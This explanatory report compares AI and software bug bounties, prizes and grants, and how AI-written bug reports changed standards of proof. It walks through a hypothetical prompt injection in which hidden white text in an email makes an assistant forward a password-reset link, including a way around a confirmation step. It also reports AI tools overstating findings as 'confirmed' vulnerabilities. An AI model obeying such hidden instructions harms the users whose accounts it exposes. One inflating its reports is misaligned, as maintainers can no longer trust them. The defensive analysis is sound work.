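| OpenAI, July 2024 | Email address for research papers | Academic work on model safety, leaks of model weights or training data, and related subjects | None |
| Google, October 2025 | Feedback button in each product | Problems with what a model writes | None |
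| Google, February 2025 | Help Centers | Non-security bugs and account problems | None |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Safety email address | Jailbreaks and similar problems | None |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | "AI derived harm" option in the researcher portal | Problems with what a model writes | Probably a confirmation email, as for other submissions |

Most of these channels are for people who have seen a model do something wrong, and none is meant for suggestions. Even at its safety address, Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate the problem, and a design proposal contains nothing to replicate.

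Kotsovinos and Flynn prefer feedback buttons because the buttons capture technical details. Those details don't help with proposals, because someone who wants a confirmation step, for example, has no particular answer to complain about.

People who report vulnerabilities usually get better treatment than people who send proposals. In July 2024 OpenAI promised them a prompt initial response, and a detailed explanation if it lowered the priority of their report. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of potential vulnerabilities within three business days, but makes no such promise for messages sent to its safety address. Google's security staff said in February 2025 that they could answer only technical vulnerability reports.

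In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *About Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses reports*, one user complained that people who sent a comprehensive report through the model behaviour form would probably hear nothing. The user suggested a few standard replies, for example saying that the report was a duplicate, was inaccurate or described a problem OpenAI had already resolved. Another user answered that many of these problems are closer to a field of research than to something OpenAI can promise to fix.

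A forum complaint is weak evidence about how OpenAI handles the form, and someone may have read a report even if nobody replied. The suggestion is still reasonable, and some of the proposed replies would also work for design proposals. Telling an author "we already had this idea" takes little effort and would spare them from trying again through the bounty.

### One idea in four submissions

The email assistant example shows how programmes would treat the same idea with different evidence. Suppose the assistant is first an OpenAI product, then a Gmail feature, then an Anthropic product. In the last row of the table, a plan for training the assistant replaces the confirmation step.

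| What the company receives | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare proposal that the assistant ask before sending | No reward | Probably "won't fix" | Probably "not applicable" or "informative" |
| A repeatable attack on a test account | Probably a reward below $7,500 | Probably up to $15,000 | Probably a reward of unknown size |
| The attack and a specific mitigation | Up to $7,500 | Probably up to $22,500 | Probably the same as for the attack alone |
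| A training plan with no attack | Probably no reward | Probably "won't fix" | Probably "not applicable" |

Only the first entry for OpenAI follows fairly directly from a published exclusion. The others are inferences from general rules, and the companies could use their discretion to decide any of them differently.

#### The bare proposal

Suppose a customer writes, "The assistant should ask me before it emails anyone I haven't written to before." OpenAI would treat this as a request for a product improvement. A Google analyst would find no attack scenario and would probably close the report because the assistant works as intended. An Anthropic analyst would find no proof of concept.

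Sending the proposal could leave the customer slightly worse off. HackerOne deducts five reputation points for a report closed as "not applicable". Google sorts its Honorable Mentions list partly by each person's ratio of valid to invalid reports. Microsoft may suspend people who send a high volume of incomplete submissions, so somebody who files a new idea every day could eventually lose access to its bounty programme.

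The companies have good reasons for refusing to pay. The security analyst can't test whether the customer is right, because the value of a confirmation step depends on how often people write to new addresses, how much the interruption annoys them, and how soon they start clicking "yes" without reading. The product team may have figures on this, but the customer and the analyst probably don't. Hundreds of customers could also have the same idea, and a rule that pays the first reporter would reward speed.

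#### The attack

A security researcher opens two accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim. OpenAI requires researchers to own any account they use as a victim, Google tells them to target only their own accounts, and Anthropic forbids attacks that would compromise anyone else's account. Anthropic also requires researchers to register the accounts with a HackerOne email address.

The attacker's account sends the white-text message, the researcher asks the assistant to summarise the victim's inbox, and the assistant forwards the reset link. The researcher restores the inbox, repeats the test 20 times and keeps a log. The attack works 14 times (70%), above OpenAI's 50% threshold.

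This report fits OpenAI's category for hijacked agents, and at Google it could earn up to $15,000 as a leak of sensitive data. At Anthropic, the log and the hidden message should satisfy the proof requirement. An analyst could still mistake the attack for a complaint about the model's responses, as happened to Rehberger in October 2025.

The researcher hasn't mentioned a confirmation step. The attack shows that something needs to change, but the company can choose the remedy. Its engineers might prefer to remove invisible text from incoming mail, or to stop the assistant from forwarding reset links. An advantage of reports that contain an attack is that the people who know the product best can decide how to repair it.

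At its Microsoft 365 Copilot event, Microsoft excluded vulnerabilities in "a user-created agent that has an insecure design or implementation". If a customer had built the email assistant with Microsoft's tools and allowed it to send mail without asking, even a repeatable attack might have earned nothing.

#### The attack with a mitigation

The researcher also adds a more careful version of the customer's idea. Before the assistant sends anything to an address the user has never written to, the mail program shows the recipient and the full message and waits for a click. The mail program enforces this step, not the language model, so hidden text can't make the model skip it. The researcher then explains the cause of the problem. The assistant can treat text in an incoming email as an instruction, and it has permission to send mail without asking the user.

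At OpenAI, the report now includes the recommended steps required for the $7,500 maximum, according to SecurityWeek, but OpenAI must also rate the issue as severe. Google's general rules of February 2025 offered one and a half times the normal reward for a report with both a root-cause analysis and "a proposed patch or effective mitigation". Google's AI programme uses the same multipliers, so a $15,000 reward could rise to $22,500.

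Google's reward panel would therefore pay nothing for the customer's idea on its own. Submitted with an attack and an analysis of the cause, the idea could help to add $7,500 to a reward. Anthropic's policy mentions no extra payment for a mitigation. If Anthropic decided to warn users about the danger and leave the assistant unchanged, the researcher might receive only the $100 documentation award.

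Google's panel would still have to decide whether the mitigation is effective. Someone who sends 30 emails a day, three of them to new addresses, would see three confirmation prompts a day instead of 30, and might read them. But the confirmation step wouldn't stop an attacker, who could tell the assistant to send the reset link to a mailing list that the user often writes to and the attacker can read. A researcher who points out this gap and suggests a separate rule for reset links gives the engineers a better repair and probably has a stronger case for the higher reward.

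#### The training plan

Suppose another researcher sends a twenty-page plan for training the assistant but doesn't demonstrate an attack. Under the plan, the developer would generate a million emails with hidden instructions and reward the model for reading the instructions without following them. If it worked, the plan could do more good than a confirmation step, because it addresses the weakness behind the earlier attack.

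OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have no rule specifically for a strategy submission that shows no attack, so readers have to infer how they would treat one. Microsoft comes closest to having such a rule. It refuses "unsolicited proposals or ideas", which is broad enough to cover a training plan, although the clause doesn't mention AI training.

An OpenAI analyst would probably regard the plan as a general product improvement. In July 2024 OpenAI also had an email address for research papers. It was willing to reward papers only in rare cases, but a plan with experimental results might have qualified. A plan with only arguments would have been less likely to. OpenAI didn't mention this route when it announced its safety programme in March 2026.

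Google's security staff would find no attack scenario in the proposal, and Google's Help Centers and feedback buttons do not suit a twenty-page paper. Anthropic's staff would find no proof of concept. The author could send the plan to Anthropic's safety address, where someone might well read it, but Anthropic asks for problems that it can replicate.

Adding an attack helps the training plan less than it helps the confirmation step. Suppose the researcher tests 500 emails and the assistant obeys the hidden text in 300 of them. A company might pay for that finding, but nobody can tell in advance how far retraining would reduce the 60% success rate, or whether the assistant would start ignoring legitimate requests. The researcher could try the method on a model with downloadable weights, though the result might not carry over to the company's model. The researcher would find it hard to present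 the plan to Google as an effective mitigation, or to OpenAI as a clear set of steps.

The researcher would probably do better to report the attack through the bounty and send the training plan separately, perhaps to one of the grant programmes or contests that pay for ideas. The plan could then be published immediately, as long as it contains no attack details. Microsoft requires researchers to keep their submissions confidential and out of conference papers until it has fixed the flaw, so a plan included in the same report as the attack may have to wait for the fix.

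## Who pays for fixes, defences and strategies?

AI companies' bounties offer little to someone who submits a training plan without demonstrating an attack, but some organisations do pay for contributions other than bug reports. Patches, which are ready-made changes to a program's code, are the easiest to buy because an engineer can read and test them. Defensive designs take more judgement to assess, and plans for how a company should develop its AI take the most. Companies have seldom offered money for such plans.

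### Patches for Android and Chrome

Google has paid extra for fixes since at least 2015, when it opened its Android programme and offered "even larger rewards" to researchers who also supplied tests and patches. It revised its Android and Chrome programmes together in spring 2026, and the two now treat outsiders' fixes differently.

Google said it would be "strongly incentivizing reports to contain proposed patches" for most Android vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Google also raised its top reward from $1 million to $1.5 million, for taking lasting control of the Titan M security chip in a Pixel phone without any action by the owner.

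Google became stricter about the Linux kernel, the core of Android. It now concentrates on the kernel components it maintains, and wants concrete proof that a flaw elsewhere in the kernel is exploitable on Android or Google's own devices. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* wrongly describes the components Google maintains as lower priority. The actual rule fits the new interest in patches, since Google can apply a patch directly to code it maintains.

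Google cut most rewards in its Chrome programme. The base reward for a memory-safety flaw, a mistake in how a program uses memory, is now $500, multiplied according to how easily an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw. Researchers told SecurityWeek that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their former size. Android Authority reported that Google also dropped two bonuses for findings that AI has made "almost routine". Google still pays up to $250,000 for a complete attack on the browser, and another $250,000 or so for defeating the MiraclePtr protection.

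Google's stated reason is that AI has made it much easier to explain a bug's cause and propose a suitable fix (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*). Google's own tools now do both for Chrome, so the company prefers a short report with a test case that triggers the bug and the files staff need to confirm it.

The scale of Chrome's automated repairs helps explain this preference. According to Android Authority, some AI agents draft candidate fixes, others check the drafts against Chromium's standards, and a third group writes tests. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. A company that can draft fixes at this rate gains little from one more draft. Android's engineers may have less of this automation, which would explain why Google still wants patches from researchers there, but that is a guess.

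Chrome still pays for some patches. Researchers can earn a patch bonus by uploading the patch to Gerrit, the website where Chromium's engineers review code, according to the 2026 version of Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*. A patch that is only attached to the report counts towards the report's quality but earns no bonus. An earlier version of the FAQ listed bonuses of $500 to $2,000 for patches that became the actual fix. If the bonus is still in that range, a good patch is worth one to four times the new base reward for finding the bug.

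Google expects to pay more in total in 2026 than the $17.1 million it paid in 2025, even though a single Chrome bug may earn less. The Next Web (2026) reported that Google paid $1,000 for a flaw that had an exploit in the wild. Google did not explain the amount. It may reflect the quality of the bug report, so it is weak evidence that Google undervalues serious flaws.

### Hardening open-source software

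Google's Patch Rewards Program pays for the kind of work that Chromium's guidance calls a "non-bug". When launching the programme in 2013, Google argued that fixing a problem often takes more effort than finding it, according to ITPro's *Google launches open source bug bounty programme*. It wanted practical improvements that went beyond repairing known bugs.

The March 2025 version of Google's *Patch Rewards Program Rules* lists examples of patches that can earn a reward, including hardening memory allocation code, isolating parts of a program from each other and removing error-prone design patterns. The panel decides case by case whether a patch that fixes only one vulnerability qualifies. Google's reason for favouring broader improvements is that many vulnerabilities come from preventable coding mistakes, or are easier to exploit because a simple protection is missing.

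The contributor first sends the patch to the project's maintainers and persuades them to accept it. It must then stay in the project for a month without anyone reverting it. The contributor can apply to Google only after that, with links to the code and an explanation of how it helps the project. A Google panel sets the reward according to the patch's complexity and impact and the project's tier.

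| What the patch achieves | Tier 1 project | Tier 2 project |
|---|---|---|
| A complicated improvement that almost certainly prevents major vulnerabilities | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| A moderately complex change with compelling security benefits | $7,500 | $1,337 |
| A modest change, or one with fairly speculative benefits | $2,000 | $500 |
| A very small change that still helps security | $500 | $100 |

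Until the end of 2025, Google doubled or tripled some of these amounts for changes that prevent memory errors by design, so the best patch could earn $45,000. Google's *Patch Rewards* gives the example of a $10,000 reward for a sandbox in Struts, a web application framework. The sandbox restricts which expressions the framework evaluates, so it can stop attacks that nobody has reported yet.

Security programmes rarely pay for "fairly speculative" benefits, but Google can because the maintainers have already decided that the change is worth having. Google doesn't want to second-guess maintainers, so it won't help a contributor whose patch they reject. Relying on maintainers saves Google a lot of work but shifts some of it to volunteers, so the panel may share a reward with maintainers who put substantial effort into a patch. Maintainers can also claim rewards for their own patches.

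Google once paid for some of this work in advance. SiliconANGLE reported in December 2019 that maintainers often chose which security features to work on based on what their sponsors wanted, and that Google would offer them money upfront. Google ended these subsidies in December 2024 and directed developers to submit completed patches instead (*Open Source Security Subsidies Rules*). Paying afterwards carries less risk for Google when a maintainer can inspect the software, but a small project without spare money may never finish the work.

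Google also pays people to extend its security tools:

- **OSV-SCALIBR** examines the outside components that a piece of software depends on. In 2025 Google began rewarding new plugins that identify components, vulnerabilities or leaked secrets such as passwords. Contributors' plugins have already helped it find and deal with leaked secrets of its own.
- **Tsunami** is a security scanner. Under Google's *Tsunami Patch Rewards Program Rules*, the Tsunami team reviews a contributor's code during development and sets the reward once it has assessed the finished work.
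- **OSS-Fuzz** tests open-source software automatically, by feeding programs large numbers of unusual inputs. Google's *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules* offer up to $5,000 for connecting a new project to it.

These contributors do not have to find a vulnerability first, but they must all deliver working code, so a good idea for a plugin earns nothing until somebody writes the plugin.

### Why outsiders can seldom patch a closed model

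Suppose a researcher wants to write a patch for the imaginary email assistant, which follows hidden instructions in incoming mail. If the mail program's source code is public, the researcher can add the confirmation step, run the tests and send the change to the developers. The model is much harder to patch, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training and no line of code makes it follow instructions from strangers.

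The developer of a closed model also keeps those numbers and the training data secret, so an outsider can't retrain the model or check whether a change has damaged its other abilities. A researcher can usually offer only material for a repair, such as training examples or a filter for incoming text. In line with this, OpenAI requires safety reports to include recommended mitigations, which leaves the company to build and test the repair.

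Outsiders have difficulty assessing even a filter that looks excellent, because only the company knows what proportion of emails are malicious and how many wrongly blocked emails its customers would tolerate. For example, a filter might catch 99% of malicious emails and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones. If one email in 10,000 is malicious, a million emails contain 100 malicious ones. The filter blocks 99 of these and 9,999 harmless emails, or about 101 harmless emails for every malicious one. If one email in 100 is malicious, the same filter blocks about as many harmless emails as malicious ones.

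Writing a patch also doesn't resolve a disagreement about design. OX Security could have written the change it wanted, because the MCP software kits are open source. But Anthropic considered the existing behaviour "expected", and maintainers who hold that view have no reason to merge the change.

### The BlueHat Prize

On 3 August 2011, Microsoft announced the BlueHat Prize for new defences against attacks on memory. Microsoft (2011) said it wanted to encourage "developing innovative solutions rather than discovering individual issues", in the hope of blocking entire classes of attack. The first prize was $200,000, the second was $50,000, and the third was a software subscription that Microsoft valued at $10,000.

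A panel of Microsoft security engineers judged the entries. According to Dark Reading's *New BlueHat Prize contest focused on new ways to defend*, practicality and functionality counted for 30% of the score, robustness for 30% and impact for 40%. Inventors kept ownership of their work, and the winners granted Microsoft a licence to use it.

Entrants had almost eight months. The last valid entry arrived at 11:51pm on 1 April 2012, and Microsoft disqualified another that came 17 minutes later, according to *BlueHat Prize Entries* (Moussouris, 2012). The panel then examined and tested the 20 valid entries. In June, Microsoft (2012) revealed three finalists, who had all chosen to target return-oriented programming (ROP). In a ROP attack, the attacker strings together short pieces of harmless code that the program already contains, rather than adding new code.

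Moussouris (2012) announced the results in July. Vasilis Pappas won first prize for kBouncer, which used an Intel processor feature that records a program's recent jumps. Microsoft (2012) explained that kBouncer looked for abnormal jumps, and that using existing hardware limited the slowdown and the development time. Ivan Fratric came second with ROPGuard, which detected ROP attacks while a program was running. Jared DeMott came third with /ROP, which made it less useful for an attacker to learn where a program keeps its code in memory. DeMott also received an unexpected $10,000 in cash, which brought the cash total to $260,000.

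The later history of these designs suggests that the panel chose useful ideas but couldn't tell how long they would last. Microsoft soon built techniques from ROPGuard, the runner-up, into EMET, a free tool for protecting Windows programs. In 2014, the academic researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published ways around kBouncer. A defence can pass every test its judges think of and still fail against an attack designed for it later. Bug reports are easier for triage staff to judge, because reproducing a flaw proves that it is real.

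Suppose a judge applies the BlueHat criteria to the two proposals for the email assistant. The confirmation step gets 9 out of 10 for practicality, 5 for robustness and 4 for impact, for a weighted score of 5.8. The training plan gets 4, 6 and 9, for a score of 6.6, and wins. But nobody knows how robust the retrained model would be. If the judge lowers the robustness mark from 6 to 2, the plan scores 5.4 and loses. The weights show how the judge reached the decision, but they don't make the guess about robustness more accurate.

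### Bounty for Defense

In June 2013 Microsoft launched a standing programme for "mitigation bypasses", which are new ways of getting past the built-in protections in Windows, rather than repeat the BlueHat Prize in the same form. Internet News' *Microsoft Puts Money on the Table for Windows 8.1 Security Research* (2013) described an additional $50,000 for defences against such techniques as a follow-up to the prize. In August 2015 Microsoft doubled the maximum for defences to $100,000, matching the top reward for an attack (eWeek, *Microsoft Puts a Bigger Bounty on Bugs*, 2015). Srinivasan's *Announcing the Windows Bounty Program* (2017) still listed the scheme among its focus areas.

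The October 2018 version of Microsoft's *Mitigation Bypass and Bounty for Defense Terms* required a technical white paper describing a defence that could effectively block an exploitation technique. In the main case, the technique had to get past the latest Windows protections. The reward depended on the idea's "quality and uniqueness", and Microsoft could reject a submission at its sole discretion.

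This is about as close as any of these companies has come to paying for a design proposal through an ordinary bounty. Someone submitting an attack had to provide a proof of concept, but someone submitting a defence needed only the white paper. The defence still had to counter a known type of attack, so a general argument for a safer Windows wouldn't have qualified.

It is unclear whether Microsoft still pays for defences. It had the programme's terms on its website in November 2025, and in July 2026 it was still telling researchers where to send ideas for mitigation bypasses. That is reasonable evidence that Microsoft still wants new attacks, but not that it would still pay for a defence. Under its general terms of November 2026, Microsoft refuses unsolicited ideas, but a product's own terms take priority if the two conflict, so the older offer could still apply. Anyone with a new defence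 for Windows would be wise to ask Microsoft before sending it.

A company that asks for defences can decide beforehand who will own them and what it will pay, which makes a later dispute with the author less likely. This helps explain the contrast with the clause on unsolicited ideas.

### The Internet Defense Prize

Facebook and USENIX, an association that organises computing conferences, created the Internet Defense Prize in 2014 to reward published academic papers on protecting people online. The first award of $50,000 went to Johannes Dahse and Thorsten Holz for a method of finding flaws in web applications where malicious input is stored and does damage later.

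The prize rose to $100,000 in 2015. A team from the Georgia Institute of Technology won it for a tool that detects a type of memory error in C++ programs. The tool had already found 11 previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which gave the judges some evidence that the method worked. Other researchers had also reviewed the paper for the USENIX Security conference, which provided more evidence.

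The prize was still active in 2023, when one of the awards went to Glaze, a tool from the University of Chicago. Glaze makes tiny changes to digital artwork so that the artist's style is harder for AI image generators to imitate. The prize's future is less certain.

This route could suit the author of the training plan after a year of experiments, but it wouldn't suit a customer with a one-sentence suggestion. The winning papers are public, so no company, including the sponsor, gets exclusive use of the idea.

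### Misuse scenarios and safety papers

OpenAI ran a contest for ideas, the Preparedness Challenge, in late 2023 and closed it at the end of that year. It asked people to imagine that they were malicious and had unrestricted access to several of its models, then describe an unusual but plausible catastrophic misuse. OpenAI judged the entries and offered up to ten entrants $25,000 each in API credits, which pay for use of its models. It also planned to publish novel ideas and look for job candidates among the best contenders.

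Entrants didn't have to demonstrate their scenarios, because demonstrating a catastrophe would be dangerous. A bounty would have been a poor way to collect such scenarios, since an analyst can't safely reproduce them. But OpenAI was rewarding descriptions of possible attacks, so a plan for preventing misuse fitted the contest less well. Credits are also worth much less than cash to someone who doesn't build anything with OpenAI's models.

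OpenAI's early offer to reward a few academic safety papers covered a wider range of work, but it promised less and listed no reward amounts or judging criteria. A researcher could reasonably have submitted a finished paper, but spending months on one in the hope of a reward would have been unwise.

In December 2024, Brown and Jaycox announced that Google planned to give grants for research on jailbreaks and other AI flaws outside its bounty's scope. Google wanted the grants partly to develop the rules that a bounty for such flaws would need. It intended them for specific researchers and wasn't openly inviting proposals.

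### Grants and prizes for AI safety research

Much of the money for longer plans comes from foundations and governments. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and staff decided which ones to consider further, so applicants could get a first opinion on an idea without writing a full paper.

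The UK government's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The project offered grants of up to £1 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. Anthropic was one of its backers, so some company money reached outside researchers through the project, even though Anthropic's bounty doesn't pay for research plans.

SafeBench, a contest run by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, offered $250,000 for new benchmarks, which are standard tests of how AI systems behave. The contest had three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, and entries closed in February 2025. A benchmark is easier to judge than a strategy because judges can run it on existing models, although they still have to decide whether it measures anything important.

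The training plan for the email assistant would suit the two grant schemes better than SafeBench, unless its author turned the million test emails into a benchmark. The other strategy submission is a policy paper on why the developer should keep its agents away from email until auditors have tested them. It would be a poor match for SafeBench and both grant schemes, and its author would need a funder that supports AI governance work.

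### First, best or in advance

| Scheme | What to submit | Who judges it | What it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Patch Rewards, March 2025 | A patch that has stayed in an open-source project for a month | The project's maintainers, then a Google panel | $100 to $15,000, before multipliers |
| BlueHat Prize, 2011–12 | A new defence against memory attacks | Microsoft's security engineers | $200,000, $50,000 and a third prize |
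| Bounty for Defense, 2018 terms | A white paper on a defence | Microsoft | Up to $100,000 |
| Internet Defense Prize, 2015 | A research paper | Facebook and USENIX | $100,000 |
| Preparedness Challenge, 2023 | A misuse scenario | OpenAI | $25,000 in credits for each of up to ten entrants |
| SafeBench, 2025 | A benchmark | Judges chosen by the organiser | Eight prizes totalling $250,000 |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | A research proposal | The AI Security Institute and its reviewers | Up to £1 million for the work |

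Bounty programmes normally pay the first person to send a valid report. This works when staff can check the report by repeating an attack. But the value of a proposal depends on what would happen if the company adopted it, and usually nobody can find that out quickly.

If a company paid for every proposal that seemed good, its reviewers' mistakes would be expensive. Suppose it receives 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are valuable, and its reviewers judge each proposal correctly 90% of the time. They accept nine of the valuable ones, but also 99 of the other 990. The company then pays for 108 proposals, and only one in twelve is valuable. More careful reviewers would improve the ratio, but they would have to be very accurate to make up for how few proposals are valuable.

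A prize limits this cost because the organiser decides in advance how many entrants to pay. Judging is also easier, because the judges only have to decide which entry is best, not what a defence is worth in dollars. Early entries have no advantage over those submitted just before the deadline, so entrants can take the time to test their work.

Ranking also helps with duplicates. All three BlueHat finalists tried to stop ROP attacks. If only the first report of a problem could be paid, an analyst might have closed two of their entries as duplicates. The panel could compare the entries and reward all three.

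The disadvantage of contests is that most entrants are not paid for their work. Seventeen of the 20 BlueHat entries won no prize. A contest also has to be open when someone has a proposal to submit, and its organiser may have to give the money to a mediocre entry if nobody sends a better one.

A grant moves the financial risk from the researcher to the funder. Funders therefore look at the applicant's record as well as the proposal, which makes it harder for unknown applicants to get a grant. But a grant can pay for the evidence that a proposal lacks. A funder might pay the researcher who proposed the training plan to retrain a small open model and measure how often it obeys hidden instructions before and after. If the rate fell from 60% to 6% and the model still followed its user's legitimate requests, a developer would have a reason to try the method on a larger model. If the rate barely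 moved, the funder would have lost the cost of a small experiment.

Ownership matters more for a proposal than for a bug report, because the idea may have a commercial use. A merged patch becomes part of an open-source project. The BlueHat inventors kept their rights. Researchers who submit to Microsoft's current bounty also keep ownership of their work, but every submission gives Microsoft a permanent, royalty-free licence to use, modify and sell its contents. Microsoft doesn't guarantee payment or credit for that use, and researchers can't withdraw the licence by leaving the programme. A researcher who includes a valuable defence in a vulnerability report therefore licenses it to Microsoft even if the report earns nothing. The licence isn't exclusive, so the researcher could still offer the defence to someone else.

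## How have AI-written reports changed the standard of proof?

A language model can write a detailed security report in minutes, whether or not the flaw exists. Checking the report takes much longer. In 2026 several programmes responded by demanding stronger evidence, and others stopped paying or stopped accepting some kinds of report.

Complaints about AI-written reports had begun by December 2024, when Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python programming language, warned of reports that were "extremely low-quality, spammy, and LLM-hallucinated", according to IT Brew's *Devs warn AI-generated, inaccurate bug reports are slamming open-source projects* (2025). The security company Akamai published an example it had generated with Claude Code. The report described a way to inject commands into a device's firmware and rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. The attack was impossible because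 the attacker could supply only a whole number, but an analyst would have had to trace that input through the code to find out.

Most of the evidence comes from open-source projects, probably because anyone can give a project's code to a model and ask it to find bugs. AI companies have faced some of the same pressure from AI-written reports, and Google runs programmes for both open-source software and AI products.

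### What changed in 2026

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, ended their bug bounty at the end of January. They had concluded that it gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, tried milder measures before the bounty closed. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that he added a form asking reporters whether they had used AI. Three or four people said they had, and after that nobody admitted it. Banned reporters could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. Fewer reports arrived after the bounty closed, but Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 12 February that some were still AI slop.

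In March, Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program, which covers projects such as the Go programming language, began requiring "higher-quality proof" for certain tiers. This could be a reproduction in Google's OSS-Fuzz testing system or a patch that the project had already merged, for example. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) presented the change as a ban on AI-generated submissions, but the rule it quoted concerns only the evidence, regardless of who or what wrote the report.

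The Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded scheme on HackerOne for open-source software, stopped accepting submissions on 27 March. This also ended rewards for flaws in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project had no bounty budget of its own. The project still accepts reports.

In late April the file-sharing project Nextcloud suspended its payments too. According to heise's *Due to AI*, Nextcloud would consider only reports that people had verified by hand and could support with screenshots, and would treat the rest as spam.

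Google went further on 1 October and stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme. It said the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

| Programme | Reason given | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| curl | Made-up problems and overload | No rewards; since 26 October, public handling of less severe flaws |
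| Google's open-source programme | Mostly invalid automated submissions | Closed to product vulnerabilities; update due in early 2027 |
| Internet Bug Bounty | More findings than projects can fix | Still paused in June 2026 |
| Nextcloud | Illegitimate AI-generated reports | Payments suspended in April 2026, described as temporary |
| Node.js | Loss of outside funding | Reports accepted without rewards |

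Google has paused only part of its open-source bug bounty. Poireault (2026) notes in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that the pause doesn't affect reports about the software supply chain, and that Google handles flaws closely linked to its AI products through its separate AI programme. But the paused part had covered "any design or implementation issue" that seriously endangered users' data. Google suggested its other programmes or Patch Rewards as alternatives, so somebody who finds a design flaw in Go but can't write the patch may have no way to be paid for reporting it until at least 2027.

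In the same period, GitHub also split its bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. Mozilla closed its web bounty to all but critical findings on 11 September and plans to reopen it in early 2027. The notice in Mozilla's *Web and Services Bug Bounty Program* gives no reason, so this closure is not good evidence of an AI problem.

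### The cost of false reports

A false report can be entirely invented, or it can draw an exaggerated conclusion from a real observation. Google received both kinds. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, describes some reports with hallucinated explanations of how to trigger a flaw and others that identified real mistakes in code that never runs.

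Even a very capable model can produce exaggerated reports. In May, curl's maintainers received an analysis by Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the security team agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug.

The team had a similar experience with a list of 45 findings from an AI scanner. Stenberg wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that 11% were vulnerabilities and 80% were bugs but not vulnerabilities. Three findings weren't bugs, and the suggested fix for another would have created the vulnerability it was supposed to remove.

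Programmes ask for a demonstration before they read the argument because this saves staff time. Suppose a programme gets 100 reports a week, 15 of them valid, and a full check takes an hour. Checking every report takes 100 hours, or 6.7 hours for each valid one. If staff first spend five minutes on each report looking for a plausible demonstration, they might close 70 false reports and one valid report that lack one. The total would then fall to about 37 hours, or 2.7 hours for each of the 14 remaining valid reports.

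That looks like an excellent trade-off unless the lost report was the most important one. The calculation would also count a good design proposal as a false report, because it would fail the five-minute test.

### Valid reports that arrive too fast

In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop had stopped being a problem after curl returned to HackerOne in March, although almost every report now involved AI. According to heise, curl was confirming 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, a higher share than in 2024, before AI-written reports became common.

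That share is close to the one in six that Brown and Jaycox reported for Google's first year of AI bounties, so programmes reject most reports even in good times. Many rejected reports are still useful. Earlier in 2026, Stenberg put the share of curl reports that described "just a bug" at about 43%. Together with the confirmed vulnerabilities, that means well over half of reports probably identified something worth fixing. The comparison with 2024 is imperfect because curl has raised its requirements and might now reject a report it would once have confirmed.

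The volume of reports changed much more. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg wrote that more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate. If the confirmed share had stayed the same since 2024, the number of real vulnerabilities reported would also have risen four- to fivefold.

Even when a good proof of concept confirms a vulnerability, the maintainers still have to judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the mistake entered the code and publish an advisory. In an email of 12 June, Stenberg counted 18 vulnerabilities awaiting publication, up from 13 a week earlier. The maintainers then refused vulnerability reports throughout July to recover. When the break ended, Stenberg knew of no resulting attacks but acknowledged that it was too soon to be sure.

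The Internet Bug Bounty paused for the same reason. It had set aside 80% of rewards for finding flaws and 20% for fixing them. Its organisers explained in the programme's policy that AI was expanding discovery and had changed the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. Google may have a similar difficulty with Android. According to Keverenge, GrapheneOS, which builds its own Android-based system, claims that Google has been "completely overwhelmed" by AI findings from inside and outside the company, and that this has affected its handling of fixes. GrapheneOS is an outside observer, so its claim is weaker evidence than Stenberg's account of his own inbox.

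A stricter standard of proof helps with false reports but does little when there are too many true ones. That may be why programmes increasingly ask for help with the repair too. In a guide on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg asks reporters for a program that reproduces the flaw and for a patch, even an imperfect one, because a fix that is 80% complete still saves time.

Stenberg has also tried to spread the work. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below "high" severity. Attackers can also read the public reports, which gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. Stenberg accepts this for the less serious flaws because he sees no other way to keep up.

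### Chromium's warning signs

Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports* is an undated guide to how its staff should treat AI-written submissions. It lists signs that a model wrote a report, such as irrelevant references to known vulnerabilities, functions that don't exist, heavy use of emojis, and dozens of reports from one person in a day.

Several of Chromium's signs that a model wrote a report apply to reports that explain an attack in theory without carrying it out. These signs include a long account of the potential impact, a bug that could exist but has no actual example, and "Explanations of hypothetical design weaknesses, especially when very long-winded". One sign isn't proof, but Chromium wants its engineers to be very suspicious when they see one.

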